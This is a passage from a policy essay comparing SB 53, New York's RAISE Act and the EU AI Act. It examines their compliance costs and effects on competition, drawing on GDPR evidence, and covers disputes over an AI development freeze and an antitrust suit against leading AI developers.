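| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Providers of models with "systemic risk", normally those over 10^25 operations | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California date comes from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), and the New York details come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass it, and he groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation.

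Because of the tenfold difference in compute thresholds, the EU's full duties would normally apply to a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while neither American law would cover it. Training such a model would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. The EU also has no revenue threshold, so a start-up with this model would have largely the same duties as Google, although the EU allows small companies simpler ways of complying.

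The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers had already agreed to replace this with the $500 million revenue test and to lower the penalties, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. The change helps well-funded start-ups, which can spend a billion dollars on training before they sell anything. Such a company has only the light duties under the revenue test, whereas the compute test would have given it the full ones.

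Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. California's legislators seem to have known this. The text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces states that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027. It also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small laboratory can't avoid the rules if it belongs to a large group.

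### Whether the laws have changed behaviour

There is little evidence that the laws have made large developers more careful. SB 53's preamble says that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, although some companies' reporting was inconsistent or incomplete. All five American developers in the Future of Life Institute's index have a framework, but this isn't evidence of the law's effect, because the practice predates it. The clearest example of a document that exists because of SB 53 is the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its voluntary one.

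SB 53 adds a legal obligation for large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and California's attorney general can sue those that don't. But the law doesn't set how strict a framework has to be, and a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Zvi's charge that a company can write one document for the law and another "for real" is therefore worth taking seriously.

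Having two safety documents isn't necessarily dishonest. A company's lawyers may want the enforceable one to be short and precise, while its safety staff set themselves stricter rules in the other. It would be a problem if the public relied on the stricter document and the company followed only the weaker one. SB 53 gives some protection against this by forbidding frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless they do so in good faith. A company that dropped a safeguard would probably be within the law if it announced the change, but it could break the law if it hid the change and kept advertising the safeguard.

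Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. A disclosure law can make such a retreat more visible but cannot prevent it.

The American fines are also tiny for the largest developers. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.001 percent of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June. A company with revenue of $50 billion could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion. A 1 percent chance of that fine has an expected cost of $15 million, fifteen times the cost of a guaranteed maximum fine for one violation in California. Developers may still fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine.

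SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that ignore their lighter duties. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes one of these duties, a basic report on each new model.

The EU has a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show this in some other way.

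Signing the EU's code of practice is a poor predictor of a company's safety rating. Mistral signed but got the lowest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index and had no published safety framework, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. Mistral may have done more than outsiders can see, because the EU's disclosures go to regulators, whereas California's go on the company's website. The European rules could therefore have changed a good deal of behaviour without leaving much public evidence.

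These laws are all too new for their enforcement to reveal much. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and the European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. California must publish its first anonymised summary of safety incidents in January 2027, and New York a year later. The state laws may not last long enough for a proper test. According to DWT's account of the RAISE Act, an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

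The signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 promised audits, which SB 53 doesn't require. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that failed an audit would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, while a Californian company that breaks its own modest framework can end up in court. A law that made the accord's audits compulsory would be stronger than either the accord or SB 53.

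### Who pays for compliance

SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare small companies most of the fixed cost of compliance, so the burden relative to revenue is greatest for companies just above the $500 million revenue threshold. Suppose the full duties cost $10 million a year. A developer with revenue of $499 million pays almost nothing, one with $501 million pays 2 percent of its revenue, and one with $50 billion pays 0.02 percent. Companies just above the threshold may well be the most likely to challenge the leaders.

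For disclosure alone, $10 million is probably too high, since developers do much of the work anyway. That figure is more plausible for the mandatory outside testing that Amodei wants for models above a compute threshold. A compute threshold helps here because any developer that reaches it has already spent a great deal on training. Testing that costs $10 million would add 2 percent to the cost of a $500 million training run, whether or not the company has any customers yet.

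The existing American laws may even help small developers slightly, since large developers have costs that small ones avoid. The claim that regulation shields large developers from competition is therefore weak for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It is stronger for the EU's rules, which have a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold, and it would be stronger still for a licensing system that covered every developer.

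SB 53 is also meant to make entry easier. It sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give more researchers and companies access to chips, though only if the state provides the money. Cheap compute would help a new frontier developer far more than an exemption from paperwork.

### What happened under Europe's data-protection law

The best evidence on regulation and competition in technology comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside companies that supplied services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely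 to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining the most.

Their measure of concentration is the sum of the companies' squared market shares. With shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, it is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the smallest company disappears and the others divide its customers in proportion to their size, the measure rises to 0.53.

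The overall effect was gone by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising, the area that regulators watched most closely.

A second study found much larger effects on small businesses. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the market and halved the number of new ones in the following months. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers lost about a third of the long-run benefit they had been getting from apps. The loss is large partly because nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so fewer new apps also means fewer successful ones.

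Neither study measures whether the law achieved its purpose. If the apps that left were the ones that handled personal data worst, some of the exits served that purpose.

The app result probably doesn't apply to the current American AI laws. The GDPR covers organisations of almost any size, including a single person who makes an app, while SB 53 exempts anyone who hasn't trained an enormous model. The app result would be a better guide to an AI law without thresholds.

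The website result may carry over better, because it depends on what customers do. A website can be liable for how its suppliers handle data, so when the rules became stricter, it was safer to keep a large, familiar supplier. A bank that is responsible for what its AI model does might likewise choose a developer with a published framework and a long record of outside tests. A small developer could then lose customers because of a law that exempts it. It might win some customers back by publishing the same documents voluntarily, but it would then take on the fixed cost that the threshold was meant to remove.

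### The dispute over a freeze

When the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, smaller developers objected that it would protect those companies. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that if everybody stops, whoever has the strongest model at the time will dominate the market.

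Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told NPR that a blanket slowdown arranged by the companies themselves would favour the few that already have the most compute, capital and customers. The AI search company Perplexity advised being sceptical of any company asking for regulation that protects its own position. Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, warned that smaller companies shut out of a market can only sell themselves to a larger company or close.

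All three companies compete with the frontier developers in some way, so their objections are as self-interested as the proposals they criticise, though that doesn't make them wrong. Unlike paperwork, a freeze prevents followers from building something better, which is their main way to win customers. Exempting small companies from reports would not solve this problem.

The effect of a freeze on competition depends largely on which developers it covers. A company six months behind would stay six months behind if every developer had to stop, but could catch up if only the leaders did. Gan estimated that a foreign rival six months behind would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped, and a domestic rival might take about as long. A government could also limit capabilities to the level of today's best models and let every developer reach that level. The leaders' technical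 advantage would then shrink during the freeze, though they would keep their chips and customers.

Letting followers catch up during the freeze would leave more companies with dangerous models. It would also shrink the leaders' lead, so they would have less time to be cautious when the freeze ended. A slowdown that is fairer to competitors may therefore be less safe, unless the followers also have to adopt strong safeguards by the time they reach the limit.

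Most of these objections are to a blanket freeze, which Amodei doesn't support. He wants the strictest rules to apply above a compute threshold, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he says a government power to block models needs protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, does want the US to negotiate a freeze with China on training and releasing new models. The smaller companies' objection is stronger against her proposal, although a government would at least set the terms of the freeze.

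### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the US. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable.

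The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. They trace it back to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

The plaintiffs object to rivals acting together to slow AI development, which they describe as a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety reasons, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between these companies control its safety.

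The plaintiffs in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". American law supports that principle. The Supreme Court took much the same view in 1978, when the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad for safety, and left that question to Congress.

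The facts may be harder for the plaintiffs. They have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives publicly praising the same essay isn't obviously one. The July statement came from employees, who asked the government for tools that would make a slowdown possible. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic followed each company's own security problems, which would explain the pauses without any agreement. The plaintiffs also have to show harm to subscribers, but Anthropic's models were improving faster in 2026 than a year earlier.

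Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and suggested in his essay that the government either mediate between the companies or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption before starting work. The two positions can be reconciled, because each company can admit outside evaluators or delay its own model without permission, but an agreement on how fast they may all develop AI would probably need the waiver.

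The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the suit and move the claims against it to arbitration, a private process. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported in late October that the plaintiffs opposed this. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported that by 16 November the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. That decision did not settle whether the companies did anything illegal. Until a court decides, cautious lawyers may advise developers not to discuss the timing of their models with each other, even where a shared delay would be safer.

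### Whether fewer developers would be safer

If regulation did drive some developers out, the effect on safety would depend on which ones left. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level depends on its distance from the nearest rival, so losing a developer six months behind would not ease the pressure on two leaders a few weeks apart. The concentration that Cohere and Bedoya fear, in which the leaders survive and the followers disappear, would therefore bring little of the benefit the model predicts from having fewer competitors.

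Followers can still be dangerous in themselves once their models are capable enough. If each developer had an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophic accident, the yearly chance of at least one accident would be about 3 percent with three developers and about 10 percent with ten. Fewer developers are also easier to supervise. METR has six employees working inside Anthropic, and the AI evaluation field is so small that it could perhaps staff three such teams, but hardly ten.

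On the other hand, having more developers means more people look for the same faults. Suppose a flaw affects every company's models and each company has a 30 percent chance of finding it in time. With five companies working independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 83 percent, compared with 51 percent for two. The others benefit only if the company that finds the flaw tells them. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to check its own records.

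Concentration also makes developers harder to punish. A government can suspend one of ten developers without much disruption. But if there are only two developers, and half the country's businesses depend on each, suspending one could do so much damage that neither would believe the threat. A regulator may also have to rely on the expertise of the company it supervises, as the FAA does with Boeing's employees.

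Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. George Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that this is the normal result, because a rule's benefits often go to a few companies while its costs are spread over many people. Suppose a rule gives three AI companies $300 million each and costs 100 million customers $15 each. The companies gain $900 million and the customers lose $1.5 billion. Each company can justify spending millions on lobbyists to get the rule passed, but hardly any customer will take the time to oppose it over $15.

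When an industry captures regulation, the rules can keep rivals out, or they can be weak. The changes to the American laws look more like weakening. California's bill lost its audits, and New York's lost its spending threshold and its higher penalties. Lawmakers may have had good reasons for these changes, but if they were responding to the industry, it got lighter duties and no new barrier to competitors.

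Anthropic also opposes two measures that a company seeking only protection would ask for. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and says that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from being sued for the harm they cause. Anthropic could still gain from strict testing rules, because it already does much of the testing and a new competitor would have to start from nothing. Legislators could reduce that advantage by paying for a shared set of tests that every developer above the threshold can use.
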